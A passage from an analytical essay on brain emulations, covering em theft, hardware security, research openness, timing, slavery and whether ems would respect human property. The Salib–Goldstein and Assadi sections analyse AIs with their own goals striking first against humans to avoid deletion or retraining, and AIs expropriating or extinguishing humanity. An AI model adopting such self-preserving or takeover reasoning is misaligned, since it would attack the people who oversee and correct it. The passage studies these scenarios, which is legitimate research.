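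Thin margins would make theft more tempting. An honest em who earns $10,000 a year and spends all of it on hardware has nothing left to invest. A thief with a stolen machine earns the same $10,000 and can spend it running a second copy. Unless thieves lose their machines often enough to cancel this advantage, the selection that Bostrom and Shulman describe would favour clans that steal.

In 1994, Hanson worried that ems could be stolen. Pirates who stole a single copy of an em might make millions of illicit copies and force them to work as slaves in hidden places, under torture that left no physical evidence. He expected this threat to make ems somewhat paranoid. They might prefer to live in physical bodies, with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in, and they might refuse to travel as files unless strong cryptography protected them.

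A pirated copy needs hardware like any other em. In a trade where pay has fallen to the price of hardware, a pirate who rents computers makes no profit from a slave's work unless the slave works harder than a free em would. Pirating ems for their labour is profitable if the pirate also steals the computers, or if the victim has rare training that keeps wages above running costs. Secure hardware would therefore prevent much of the slavery Hanson feared, even if pirates sometimes obtained a copy. This is a good reason to focus on CPU cycles, as Eckersley and Sandberg do.

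Secure hardware would do less to protect what an em knows. A stolen copy of a bank's head of security remembers how the bank protects its accounts. The thieves can restart the copy from the same save and try one lie, bribe or threat after another until something works, then use it on the original. Shulman's superorganisms would test the loyalty of their guards in much the same way. If a million guards came from one save, whatever corrupted one of them would probably corrupt the rest. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley* (2015) describes a similar problem in ordinary computing. A heavily protected design shared by many systems can be very hard to break into, but a single break-in compromises all of them. Eckersley considered it an open question whether a more varied mix of systems would be safer.

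### When the attacker always wins

One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". Readers on the forum of Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction project, called it intriguing and disturbing in the thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*.

If attackers always won, nobody could count on keeping a computer, or the ems on it, for long. Savings invested in em firms would be worth little, and few people would lend money to create a copy that someone else could take. An attacker would also gain more from war than in Shulman's example of a surprise attack. A state that broke into its rival's computers could delete the ems there without damaging the hardware and then run its own ems on it, increasing its population by as much as it reduced the rival's.

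Like Shulman's two superorganisms, each state would have a reason to strike first. Even defensive work could look like an attack, because searching a rival's networks for signs of a planned intrusion uses the same methods as preparing one. Fast ems would make the danger worse by leaving human leaders little time to negotiate. If ems ran at a hundred times human speed, they would have 200 subjective days in a single weekend to look for a way into a rival's networks.

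The word "always" overstates the defender's helplessness, because someone who notices an intrusion can switch off the power. Owners could also keep ems on machines with no network connection, and Eckersley recommended isolated backups for critical systems in any case. But an isolated em can't sell its work to distant customers, and cutting the power stops everyone who lives on the machine. A world that relied on these methods might keep the peace between fortified data centres but lose much of the trade that was supposed to make it rich.

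A contributor to the forum thread adds that if other kinds of AI came before ems, a highly competent one could hack or enslave an em relatively easily. Since human-level AI will probably arrive before the first em, the computers that run ems may have to withstand attackers far more skilled than any human.

### Whether anyone can enforce ownership

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively lean towards the view that em computers could be kept secure, and they point to some arguments for it. That doesn't mean existing computers are secure enough. In the 2015 conversation, Eckersley sided with researchers who thought that truly secure systems would require rebuilding hardware from the ground up.

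Eckersley gave two reasons. First, manufacturers design processors for speed, and fast designs leak information through side channels. An attacker can learn secrets by measuring how long a calculation takes, how much power it draws or what radio waves it gives off. Second, computers contain many smaller computers whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody has rigorously re-engineered them to resist modern attacks. His example was the baseband chip, which runs low-level control programs in a mobile phone. These chips had well-documented bugs that let an attacker seize a phone remotely, and he knew of no credible plan to build secure ones. He also observed that companies usually reward AI researchers for being first to solve a problem, so the researchers have little reason to work on security. The safer of the two worlds may therefore be possible, but somebody would have to fund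 the security work well in advance.

By late 2026, both attackers and defenders use AI to find flaws in software, and it isn't clear who will gain more. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025) argues that defenders could, because AI might reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm them and because they can slow an intruder down in ways that an intruder can't slow them. The report considers this advantage far from guaranteed, since defenders also have to keep up with faster discovery of new flaws. For now, faster discovery strengthens the case that a world of ems would be dangerous, because an attacker can use a new flaw at once, while a repair has to reach every machine. The balance could be quite different decades from now, when ems might exist.

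### Open or closed research

Whether emulation research should be public also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that openness makes emulation safer if the computers that run ems can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Because they lean towards thinking these computers can be secured, they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

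If computers are secure, publishing the emulation software would let many firms and countries start at about the same time, so none would get a long head start in which to build an army of copies or take over every trade. Outsiders could also look for errors in the software, including the kind that would drive an em mad. But if computers are insecure, any thief could use the published software to turn stolen machines into workers. If the software were secret, the thief would have to steal that too.

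However, secrecy is most needed if attackers can break into any computer, and in that case they can also steal the program from the laboratory that keeps it. Secrecy might still limit the program to a few skilled thieves and delay everyone else, which could help if people used the time to rebuild their hardware. Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication, because a laboratory can't take back a program it has published.

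Researchers can share the software that runs ems without sharing the scans. A scan is a person whom anyone with the software could wake, question and copy. A research community could publish all its methods and still guard every scan, which would keep most of the benefits of openness and leave pirates with no one to exploit.

### Whether earlier is safer

Eckersley and Sandberg also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Hanson agrees that early ems would be easier to adapt to, and in his 1994 essay he advised against trying to delay them.

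The argument concerns the effects of delay. If computing costs halve every two years, a ten-year delay halves them five times, so the same budget runs 32 times as many ems. The table starts with a cost of $350 million a year to run one em on today's chips, and assumes that investors spend $35 billion a year on ems as soon as they can.

| Ems become possible | Cost of running one for a year | Ems in the first year |
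|---|---|---|
| Now | $350 million | 100 |
| In 10 years | $10.9 million | 3,200 |
| In 20 years | $342,000 | 102,400 |
| In 30 years | $10,700 | 3.3 million |

A delay removes the decades in which ems are few and expensive, when courts could settle the first disputes and workers could see what was coming. It doesn't reduce the number of ems in the thirtieth year, because the budget buys 3.3 million of them then regardless of when the technology arrived. After a 30-year delay, the em population goes from zero to 3.3 million in a year, instead of doubling every two years as it would with no delay.

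Early ems would also be hard to steal. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the state of one em's synapses would fill three to five petabytes. Copying four petabytes over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes 37 days, which gives the owner time to notice, although an insider could carry the same data out on 200 large disks. Running the stolen copy would be harder still, since it would need about 20,000 chips that synchronise every tenth of a millisecond. A thief couldn't use hacked machines around the world, because waiting 20 milliseconds at each step for messages to cross the internet would make the em think 200 times more slowly than a person. The thief would need a large part of a data centre, and its owner would probably notice the missing capacity. The memo also estimates that all the AI chips in the world could run only about 2,000 ems in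 2026. This protection disappears once an em fits on one cheap machine.

Waiting also has advantages, because it would give governments longer to agree on rules and engineers longer to rebuild hardware in the way Eckersley wanted. His view of hardware is therefore in tension with the paper's view of timing, since ems that arrived sooner would run on less secure computers. The bulk of early ems would partly make up for this by making them harder to steal. Waiting would be more reassuring if somebody were using the time to rebuild the hardware, because otherwise ems become easier to steal while computer security stays the same.

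### Which technology comes last

The order in which the technologies needed for ems arrive matters more than the date when ems become possible. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, explored this with 100,000 random histories. For each one, the model drew the level of detail an emulation would need, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for the price of computing, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Ems became possible when the last of the three technologies arrived. Among the histories in which that happened, it happened before 2064 in 50% and before 2040 in 2.4%. In a fifth of all the histories, computers never became powerful enough.

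Hardware came last in 56% of the successful histories, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When hardware comes last, society gets plenty of warning, because researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and be waiting for computers that can emulate a human. When neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough can be sudden, perhaps after so long without visible progress that most people have stopped paying attention. When scanning comes last, a few brains may serve as templates for a great many ems.

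Sandberg measured the shock by "overshoot", the number of ems that $1 million could run when ems arrive. When hardware comes last, this is never more than one, since a project starts as soon as it can afford a single em. In the other cases, cheap computers have already accumulated by then. The densest half of the model's results lies below 1,000 ems, but the top quarter reaches several billion and the top tenth reaches 10^16. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these extremes, and warned that the model mostly combines Sandberg's own guesses. The results also depend heavily on the choice of data. With an older set of computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% of the successful histories and hardware in only 32%, so the abrupt cases became the majority.

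In the model, ems tended to arrive earlier in histories where neuroscience or scanning came last than in those where hardware did, so an early date does not guarantee a gradual start. "Sooner is safer" is therefore too simple, but progress in neuroscience and scanning does make the start more gradual if the price of computing follows the same path anyway. At today's prices, $1 million would run one em for 25 hours, so a breakthrough in neuroscience this year would cause very little overshoot, whereas the same breakthrough in 2056 could cause a lot.

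Eckersley and Sandberg add a weaker prediction, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more ems would then exist at the start. If thousands of people's scans were already in storage when somebody learned to run them, the first ems could be copies of many different people. If scanning were the last step to be achieved, the first ems might all be copies of one person, which would suit a dictator or a superorganism. But a larger starting population would also be a more abrupt change, and they acknowledge that this prediction depends more on the scenario.

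### Half a brain

The timing dispute has so far compared early ems with late ones, but it looks different if ems are also competing with other kinds of AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises three reasons Bostrom gave for thinking emulation a safer route to human-level AI: people have long experience of understanding human minds, an em would probably inherit human motives, and the huge investment in scanners and hardware would slow the transition. The paper also mentions a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most valuable contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, and the least feasible. *Whole brain emulation*, from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, adds that emulated worms would give warning that emulated humans were coming. It also lists reasons against hurrying, including that developers could use the same technology to build less safe kinds of AI.

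*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is entirely about that objection. Benson-Tilsen thinks a true em would be very good news because it could make itself more intelligent and then help prevent an AI disaster. The paper argues that the harm comes from research that stops partway. Researchers will be able to emulate parts of what makes brains powerful, such as the way neurons learn, long before they can emulate a whole person, and AI companies will take those parts and train them into something other than an em. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that a project is far more likely to end in that range than to get past it.

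A project might avoid this in two ways. It could work in secret until it had finished, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could keep such a large and long effort from leaking. It could also copy the brain without trying to understand it, much as Eckersley and Sandberg recommend. Benson-Tilsen replies that scientists would have to fill the gaps in their data with machine learning, which makes the result more capable without making it more human. A commenter who disagrees with other parts of the essay also considers copying without understanding impractical, saying that the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 game Pong in real time by simulating each of the machine's transistors.

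Partial results are already in demand. In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Flourish, a company developing AI models inspired by the brain, had raised $500 million. Flourish says it wants its models to use much less power than language models do.

The same commenter argues that the essay treats very different kinds of research alike. A map of a whole brain's wiring would add little to what AI developers could already learn about the cortex, which does most of the learning, because thousands of papers describe it and a map is only a snapshot. The map could reveal much more about the older regions that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion, which might help people design AI with better motives. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the essay is not mainly about projects that only map wiring, and that it is hard to be sure what they would contribute. The concession matters because a store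 of scans made before anyone understands them is close to what Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for.

The size of the harm is also in doubt. The LessWrong memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI. Benson-Tilsen would say that neuroscience has contributed little because it hasn't got very far. Both views can be right, since a one in a thousand chance of bringing AI forward by three years also averages about a day. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much the same money would do for safety, which according to the memo is very little.

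Another commenter says that leaks hardly matter when AI companies are advancing so quickly without brain research. Benson-Tilsen answers that leaks would matter if governments banned AI development, because emulation laboratories would be discovering the algorithms that the ban was meant to keep out of reach. According to the memo, ems could also help most during a ban, when there would be time to build them and they would have nothing better to compete with. The memo's estimate of the chance that ems are useful and such a ban holds is about 1%.

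## Would ems keep respecting the property of humans?

Secure computers would protect human savings from theft, but they wouldn't stop a majority of ems from changing the law. Hanson expects ems to keep paying the retired humans who live on investments, mainly because ems would rely on the same law to deal with one another. To test that claim, we need to ask what stops a strong majority from robbing a weak minority today, and whether those restraints would still work if the majority wasn't particularly fond of the minority.

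### A promise to side with the victim

In a large group with no law, where no member is stronger than all the others combined, the strongest coalition takes what it likes until a new coalition forms and robs it in turn. Everyone loses something in the fighting, but the strongest coalition gains overall by continuing. Law ends this if nearly everyone promises in advance to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. A gang that could easily overpower a farmer then has to face the whole group. The farmer doesn't need strength or friends, as long as those who keep the promise hold most of the group's power.

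On this view, a statute that let everyone rob one minority would be unlawful, because the majority would be breaking its promise. Two things discourage the majority from doing so, and both should work on any mind that can plan ahead.

Plotting to rob the minority is dangerous because the plotter has to win over a majority without alerting anyone who will call on the rest to punish the plot. People who hear of the plan and keep quiet risk punishment too, so they have a reason to report it. If a plotter needs 1,000 allies and each person approached has a 1% chance of informing, the chance that nobody informs is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

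Looters also risk being robbed next. Once a majority has robbed one minority, everybody knows it can be done, and the next robbery is easier to organise. Anyone who joins the first robbery gains a share of the loot but is more likely to lose everything later. Even those who feel sure of staying on the winning side will find it harder to recruit those who don't.

Neither protection requires kindness, but kindness also restrains people today, so it is hard to judge how much the law achieves by itself. For example, people don't rob the left-handed as a group, but most wouldn't want to anyway. The treatment of criminals, unpopular foreigners and hated religious minorities is better evidence. Others often do take their property, openly or under a legal pretext, but probably less of it than they would without any law. Ems would start out with ordinary human sympathies, so kindness would give humans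 some extra protection at first. That protection could weaken if lenders and employers kept choosing ems for other qualities.

### Where the line would fall

Both protections get weaker when an obvious line divides the strong from the weak. A plotter then has less need to recruit allies in secret, because each member of the stronger side can guess that the others would join. Game theorists call such an obvious meeting point a Schelling point. If no other division in society is as sharp, the looters can also reassure themselves that the robbery will end there.

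Humans have bodies and ems are files, which is about as sharp as a division can be. Hanson's separate em cities would make it sharper, and so would the fact that ems work and humans don't. The difference in speed would also make friendships between ems and humans hard to keep up. An em running at a thousand times human speed would wait almost 17 hours if a human took a minute to answer a question, and could live for a thousand years between one of a human sister's birthdays and the next.

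But speed doesn't divide ems from humans, because retired ems would be slow too. Looters who targeted everyone slow or idle would be attacking a group that most working ems hoped to join. Humans are in more danger if the looters target people for being biological, since no em will ever belong to that group. The shared institutions that Hanson recommends would make it harder to single out humans, whereas separate legal codes for humans and ems would make it easier.

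Copy clans would make plotting easier. Caplan observes that most ems in Hanson's scenario descend from a few exceptional humans, so a few clans might hold most of the power. If the plotter in the earlier example needed the leaders of only 20 clans, the chance that none of them informed would rise to 82%. Ems could also sound each other out more safely than people can. A clan leader could start a saved copy of a colleague, describe the plan, note the answer and delete the copy. Two clans that distrusted each other could use one of Hanson's sealed "safes" to find out whether both favoured a robbery. Police could use the same methods to look for plots, so the effect of these methods would depend largely on who controlled them.

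On the other hand, clans would create more divisions among ems. A clan of ten million contract lawyers is as easy to identify as the human race, and an ambitious rival might want its hardware. If the large clans robbed the humans, the small ones could easily see that they might be next. Clans therefore make looters' fear of being robbed in turn more reasonable, but also give looters better ways to conspire. Which effect is stronger depends on how many clans there are and how evenly they share power.

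### Thirty-three generations in a year

Even a small chance that each generation of ems would expropriate humanity could add up quickly in human time. In his 2016 exchange with Hanson on Econlib, Caplan supposed that this chance was only 0.5%. Because ems experience millennia in one human year, he put the chance per human year at around 40%. His figures imply about a hundred em generations per human year.

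The result doesn't depend on generations that short. At a thousand times human speed, a calendar year contains 1,000 subjective years, or about 33 generations of 30 years each. If each generation has a 1% chance of turning on humans, the chance that at least one does so within the year is

1 − 0.99^33 ≈ 0.28

or 28%. Over two years it is 49%. A risk of 1% per generation may sound pessimistic, but it amounts to one expropriation every 3,000 years on average. Few human societies have lasted a fraction of that time without a conquest or revolution in which many owners lost their property, though the ruin of an entire class is rarer.

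The calculation treats the risks as independent, so that each generation faces the same 1% whatever happened before. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Risk that a generation turns on humans | Chance within one calendar year |
|---|---|
| 1% in every generation, independently | 28% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each generation | 9% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by a twentieth each generation | 56% |
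| 1% in the first generation and none afterwards | 1% |

In a short assessment of Hanson's book, also on Econlib, Caplan argues that the risk would rise over time if ems thought like ordinary people. Within a few em generations, they would develop a separate identity and social network. To them, humans would then be a small group of outsiders who held most of the wealth and contributed nothing. But he expects people to copy the most robot-like humans instead.

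The risk could also fall over time. Courts and contracts that have survived ten generations may be more likely to last than new ones, and each generation would have more savings and precedents that depend on them. Some kinds of expropriation also could not happen at em speed. Ems could cancel human shareholdings in an afternoon if the records were on their computers, but to seize farmland they would need vehicles and machines, which would not move faster just because their drivers think quickly.

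Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and only for the year or two that the em era might last. Caplan wrote back that he wasn't asking for guarantees but wanted to know what was wrong with his argument, which implied that humans were likely to be wiped out about a year into the em era. Hanson's answer doesn't identify a flaw in that argument. Limiting the forecast to a year or two doesn't help much when the chance of disaster over that period is between 28% and 49%. Defending the hope would require showing that the risk per generation is far below 1%, or that it falls quickly. The risk per generation would have to be about 0.03% to keep the yearly risk down to 1%.

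### Strike first or trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein used game theory to ask when humans would benefit from peace with AI systems, and the systems from peace with humans. They considered systems that are about as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer gains by deleting or retraining it, which would stop the system from achieving its goals, so each has a reason to act before the other does. In each cell of the table, the first number is what the AIs get and the second is what humans get. Their sizes are illustrative.

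| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

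A law against deleting or mistreating AIs would help only in some cases. If it left an obedient AI with 1,500 and its human users with 3,500, the AI would do better to obey than to fight, and the humans would do better to keep using it than to leave it alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that value could satisfy both, since the AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer using it. Humans would also give something up under such a law, so the AI has reason to doubt that it will last.

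Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the winner of a war could ignore the courts or destroy them. But a court can enforce an ordinary sale, such as computer time in exchange for a vaccine. In their example, an honoured sale gives each side 3, while a breach leaves each with 2 after damages and legal costs. A successful attack gives the attacker 5,000 but ends all trade. If the two sides stay at peace, they can keep trading, and after 1,667 sales each has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would have given it.

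| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Mutual war is still possible, because a side that expects an attack should attack. The more trade is worth, the less trust the two sides need. If trade is worth 5,100 to each in the long run, each should strike first if it sees more than a one in eleven chance that the other will. If trade is worth 10,000, each should keep trading unless it puts that chance above five in six. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would also show AIs that humans understood the gains from trade and meant to pursue them.

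Evidence from human conflicts mostly supports the idea that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. All of these cases involve people who live at the same speed and still need one another's goods.

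That last condition is the hardest for Hanson's humans to meet. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if human labour loses its value. They hope that comparative advantage will preserve it, because an AI short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and keep the chips for better uses. An AI short of energy would not have this reason to hire humans, since they consume energy too. When Filan questioned Salib about this in *44*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Salib agreed that wages might fall below what humans need to live, and that explaining a task to a human might cost more than the work was worth. He also agreed that if both sides could foresee a date in the near future when trade would no longer benefit them, they would expect war then and so have reason to start it now. In Hanson's scenario, humans have already stopped working. They can still sell land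 and other assets, but they can sell land only once, and ems could use a field just as well by seizing it as by renting it.

Ems would also have to be very patient to prefer trade to attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if the discount is large enough, no number of trades would be enough. Suppose each sale is worth 0.1% less than the one before. All future sales together are then worth 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, less than the 5,000 from an attack. An em running at a thousand times human speed who trades with a human once a day waits 2.7 subjective years between sales, so even slight impatience would add up. Trading with many humans at once would bring the gains sooner, and selection among ems may favour patience, as Hanson's summary of the research on investors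 suggested.

Copying is another difficulty. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves without oversight, because a fast-growing population of copies that coordinated easily could upset the incentives for peace. Uncoordinated development would not have this limit. They also note that copies with identical goals may act as one decision-maker, which is roughly what Shulman expects of superorganisms. For ordinary ems, however, their model is too pessimistic because it treats humans as one player and the other minds as another. This assumes the clear division that Hanson wants to prevent, but an em with human creditors and em rivals might not fit clearly on either side.

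### Owners with nothing to sell

Guive Assadi has a case for peace that doesn't depend on humans having jobs. Filan interviewed him in *48*, a 2026 episode of the same podcast, about giving property rights to AI systems with lasting goals. Assadi thinks AIs that earned wages and held savings would come to rely on the property system, and would not want to damage it by robbing the humans who were part of it.

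Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where all property together is worth something like a trillion dollars. The other 49 states have enough votes to change the constitution, take everything and share it out, and they would easily win a war over it. But people in the rest of the country would then wonder who was next, and would stop building things they expected to lose. Assadi also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of the two largest cities by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations can't explain the whole collapse.

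Filan doubted that any of this would protect people who produce nothing. AIs could agree to rob only the unproductive, and every AI that still worked would be safe. Assadi replied that AIs become obsolete too. A model that earns good wages now will one day have savings and no job, as humans would, so it won't want a rule that lets others rob the unemployed. Even the best AIs, which had no such fear, would have to consider how weaker ones would react. Suppose the best AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. If the best ones robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay, which could cost the best ones more than they gained from the robbery.

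This part of the argument applies better to ems than to AIs. Assadi also suggested that AIs might want to retire, but didn't want to rely on it, and Filan pointed out that anyone building an AI for work would prefer one without that wish. Ems would come from people, and many people look forward to retirement. If Hanson is right that minds grow rigid with age, ems would also expect to become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries, which at their usual speed would take a few months of calendar time. But members of a superorganism would have little fear of this, because they accept deletion and the group trains a new template when one becomes outdated. The groups that Shulman expects to win the competition would therefore be the least worried about how society treats retired workers.

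Filan next objected that minds that can copy themselves gain more from conquest. If the other states seized Alaska, they could not fill it with copies of their own citizens, but AIs could run copies of themselves on any computer they captured. Assadi answered that computers are much easier to wreck than land, so victims who saw the attack coming could destroy them before they were captured. Filan thought owners would protect valuable machines better in future, and both treated the question as open. The question matters more for relations among ems than for humans, whose bodies can't run anybody's copies. Humans would have land, power stations and shares to lose, and if they fought back, the em cities would give them a few concentrated targets.

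They also argued about how people treat animals. People take what they want from pigs and don't worry that cleverer beings will later treat people the same way. Assadi said this is because animals can't understand an offer or keep a bargain, and because most people have never thought about a future with cleverer beings, whereas AIs would know from the start that better AIs were coming. Filan replied that AIs might have ways of cooperating that humans could not grasp, which would put humans in the position of the pigs. Assadi compared humans in that situation to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand how Amazon is organised, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream, because both belong to the same legal system and he understands enough of it to buy and sell. Ems are again an easier case than AIs, because many would have signed contracts before they were scanned.

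The objection closest to Caplan's was that property rights might break down. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of starting some expropriation, which would give the others less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, and hoped AIs would police one another to protect the system. Assadi guessed that the risk of human extinction or something similar would be between 5% and 10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. Much of the remaining risk came from the possibility that a single AI, or a tightly coordinated society of them, would quickly outgrow the rest of the economy and no longer need it. The nearest equivalent among ems would be a dominant superorganism.

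### Losing part of it

Humans could also lose much of their property without losing all of it. Assadi argues that conquerors have seldom taken everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility because that made Mexico easier to govern, and an adviser talked the Mongols out of turning China into pasture by pointing out that they could tax the Chinese instead. These examples offer limited reassurance, because the conquered people were useful. Aztec nobles could give orders that people obeyed and Chinese farmers grew grain, while retired humans would have only their assets to offer.

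The treatment of the Cherokee is a closer parallel. Thomas Jefferson wanted to press Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and trade the rest for ploughs and training. Andrew Jackson later broke the agreements and took the land. Assadi considers Jackson's policy irrational even on selfish grounds, because tribes further west learned that the United States could not be trusted. But Assadi thinks Jefferson's plan made economic sense, without calling it just. Filan noted that it too took a lot from people who had little choice.

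Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful division that gives them more than that. If ems were instead certain to win, they could expect 80%, so they would prefer peace only if it left humans with less than a fifth of the total. Humans who owned half of everything would do better to surrender three-fifths of their property than to fight. In the earlier example with capital fixed, a fifth of output after copying is still about six times what the whole economy produced before. But humans could keep that fifth only while they could still destroy that much in a war, and em engineers would have a thousand subjective years in every calendar year to work on preventing that.

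## Would ems own themselves or be owned?

Hanson's hope for retired humans assumes that ems can own things, because an em without savings or contracts has little reason to defend property law. But ems are software, and people own software. Courts that secure property rights could enforce an em's ownership of property or someone else's ownership of the em equally well.

In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson divides ownership of a person into control over their pain, their actions and their income. A slave is someone whose pain, actions and income are all under another person's control. In practice, this control is often divided. Some owners let skilled slaves keep part of what they earned and eventually buy their freedom, while a debtor gives up part of their income but otherwise lives as they like.

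### Free, indebted or owned

An em that owns itself decides whether anyone may copy it, and a copy keeps whatever it earns above its running cost. This control protects the copy only if the original cares what happens to it. *Superintelligence 18* is a set of notes for an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about advanced machine minds. A commenter there points out that some egoists wouldn't identify with their copies and would agree to copying with hardly any assurances. Such a person could take a fee and leave the copy in a bad job that it would remember agreeing to.

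A free em also needs hardware to run on. A reader of Overcoming Bias argues that whoever sells computing time could take almost everything a free em earns, since the em's only alternative is not to run at all. That is right if one company controls all the data centres. It could then collect most of a slaveholder's income without owning any ems. If there are many sellers, one who charges $90 for hardware that costs $10 will lose customers to one who charges $80, and the price keeps falling. So self-ownership is worth much more to ems who own their hardware or can choose between hosts.

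A whole copy clan could also own itself as a unit. Another commenter on the reading-group notes proposes that the law treat each clan as one citizen with one vote, and hold the whole clan responsible for any member's crimes. Clans would then gain no votes by copying, and would have to support the copies they made. However, copies drift apart, and a copy that has changed enough ought to be able to leave. Someone else in the discussion asks how much change is enough, and how the law could forbid a clan to abuse its members if it lets the clan kill them. Without answers to these questions, clan self-ownership could allow a clan's leaders to own everyone else in it.

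An indebted em starts life owing the money that paid for its creation. In Hanson's 1994 essay, the original can still refuse to make the copy, and both lender and copy expect to gain. Suppose a copy borrows $50 at 10% interest, costs $10 a year to run and earns $16. After paying $5 in interest, it has $1 a year left to pay off the loan. If later copies start with smaller loans and push the wage down to $14, the first copy has only $4 a year for interest, and its debt grows every year. If the lender can then take back the hardware, a copy that defaults is deleted. Power would concentrate among the lenders, and indebted ems would have less reason than free ones to defend the legal system, because a revolt that cancelled all debts would make them richer.

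Hanson thinks debt would give investors nearly everything they could get from slavery, so "debt should be good enough". But he reports that about 0.3% of the world's people are slaves today, mostly in debt bondage. An em can end up in much the same position if it can't repay its loan, change employer or declare bankruptcy. Debt is better than slavery because of the rights the debtor keeps.

If a firm owns an em, the firm keeps everything the em earns above its running cost and can copy or delete it without its consent. An owned em has no savings to protect, and if it expects to be deleted anyway, threats of punishment won't deter it from revolting. Ownership by firms also concentrates power the most. Hanson thinks that billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job. If the copies owned themselves, they would form a few dozen very large clans.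 But if the people scanned had signed their scans over to one company, its shareholders would own most of the world's workforce and could staff an army from it.

### Whether threats would work

Caplan (2016) expects that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. This is slightly weaker than the claim Hanson has attributed to him, that all ems would be slaves with no human personality. Caplan argues that people feel little sympathy for anything that isn't human, so the law would give ems little protection. Elsewhere on Econlib (2016), he predicts that people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game.

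The humans who make the first ems will choose which brains to copy and the conditions the copies wake up in. Caplan says that without moral or legal barriers, the only thing stopping a selfish owner from ruling by fear is not knowing what each worker can do. An owner who threatens to kill everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile would have to kill nine-tenths of the workforce. But copies of the same brain have the same abilities, so the owner can give a few dozen of them a life-or-death reason to excel, record what they achieve and demand the same from the rest. Caplan doesn't expect the ems to rebel, because owners would breed them for docility as farmers breed livestock.

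None of this troubles Caplan much, because he doubts that ems would be conscious. If he is right, his scenario makes humans rich and safe without harming anyone. He accepts on Econlib that the lives of conscious ems would be "hard, if not hellish". A reader replied that the scheme depends on ems responding to pain as people do, which is a reason to treat them as conscious.

Hanson answered that most people in history haven't been slaves, even when competition was strong. In *The Future of Slavery* he puts slaves at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, shows that the second figure is wrong, since the share ran from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson also wondered whether Southern owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors because credit markets were poor. Bradley Hansen notes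 that credit for buying slaves was well developed, which favours Hanson's preferred explanation, that close control by threat was especially productive on plantations.

History is also a poor guide here because owners could copy ems instead of raising children. Hanson says that slave populations usually shrank until a war supplied more captives, because interest rates were too high for owners to profit from raising slave children. He accepts that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill the whole slave sector. The number of slaves would then depend on how many jobs slaves could do better or more cheaply than free workers.

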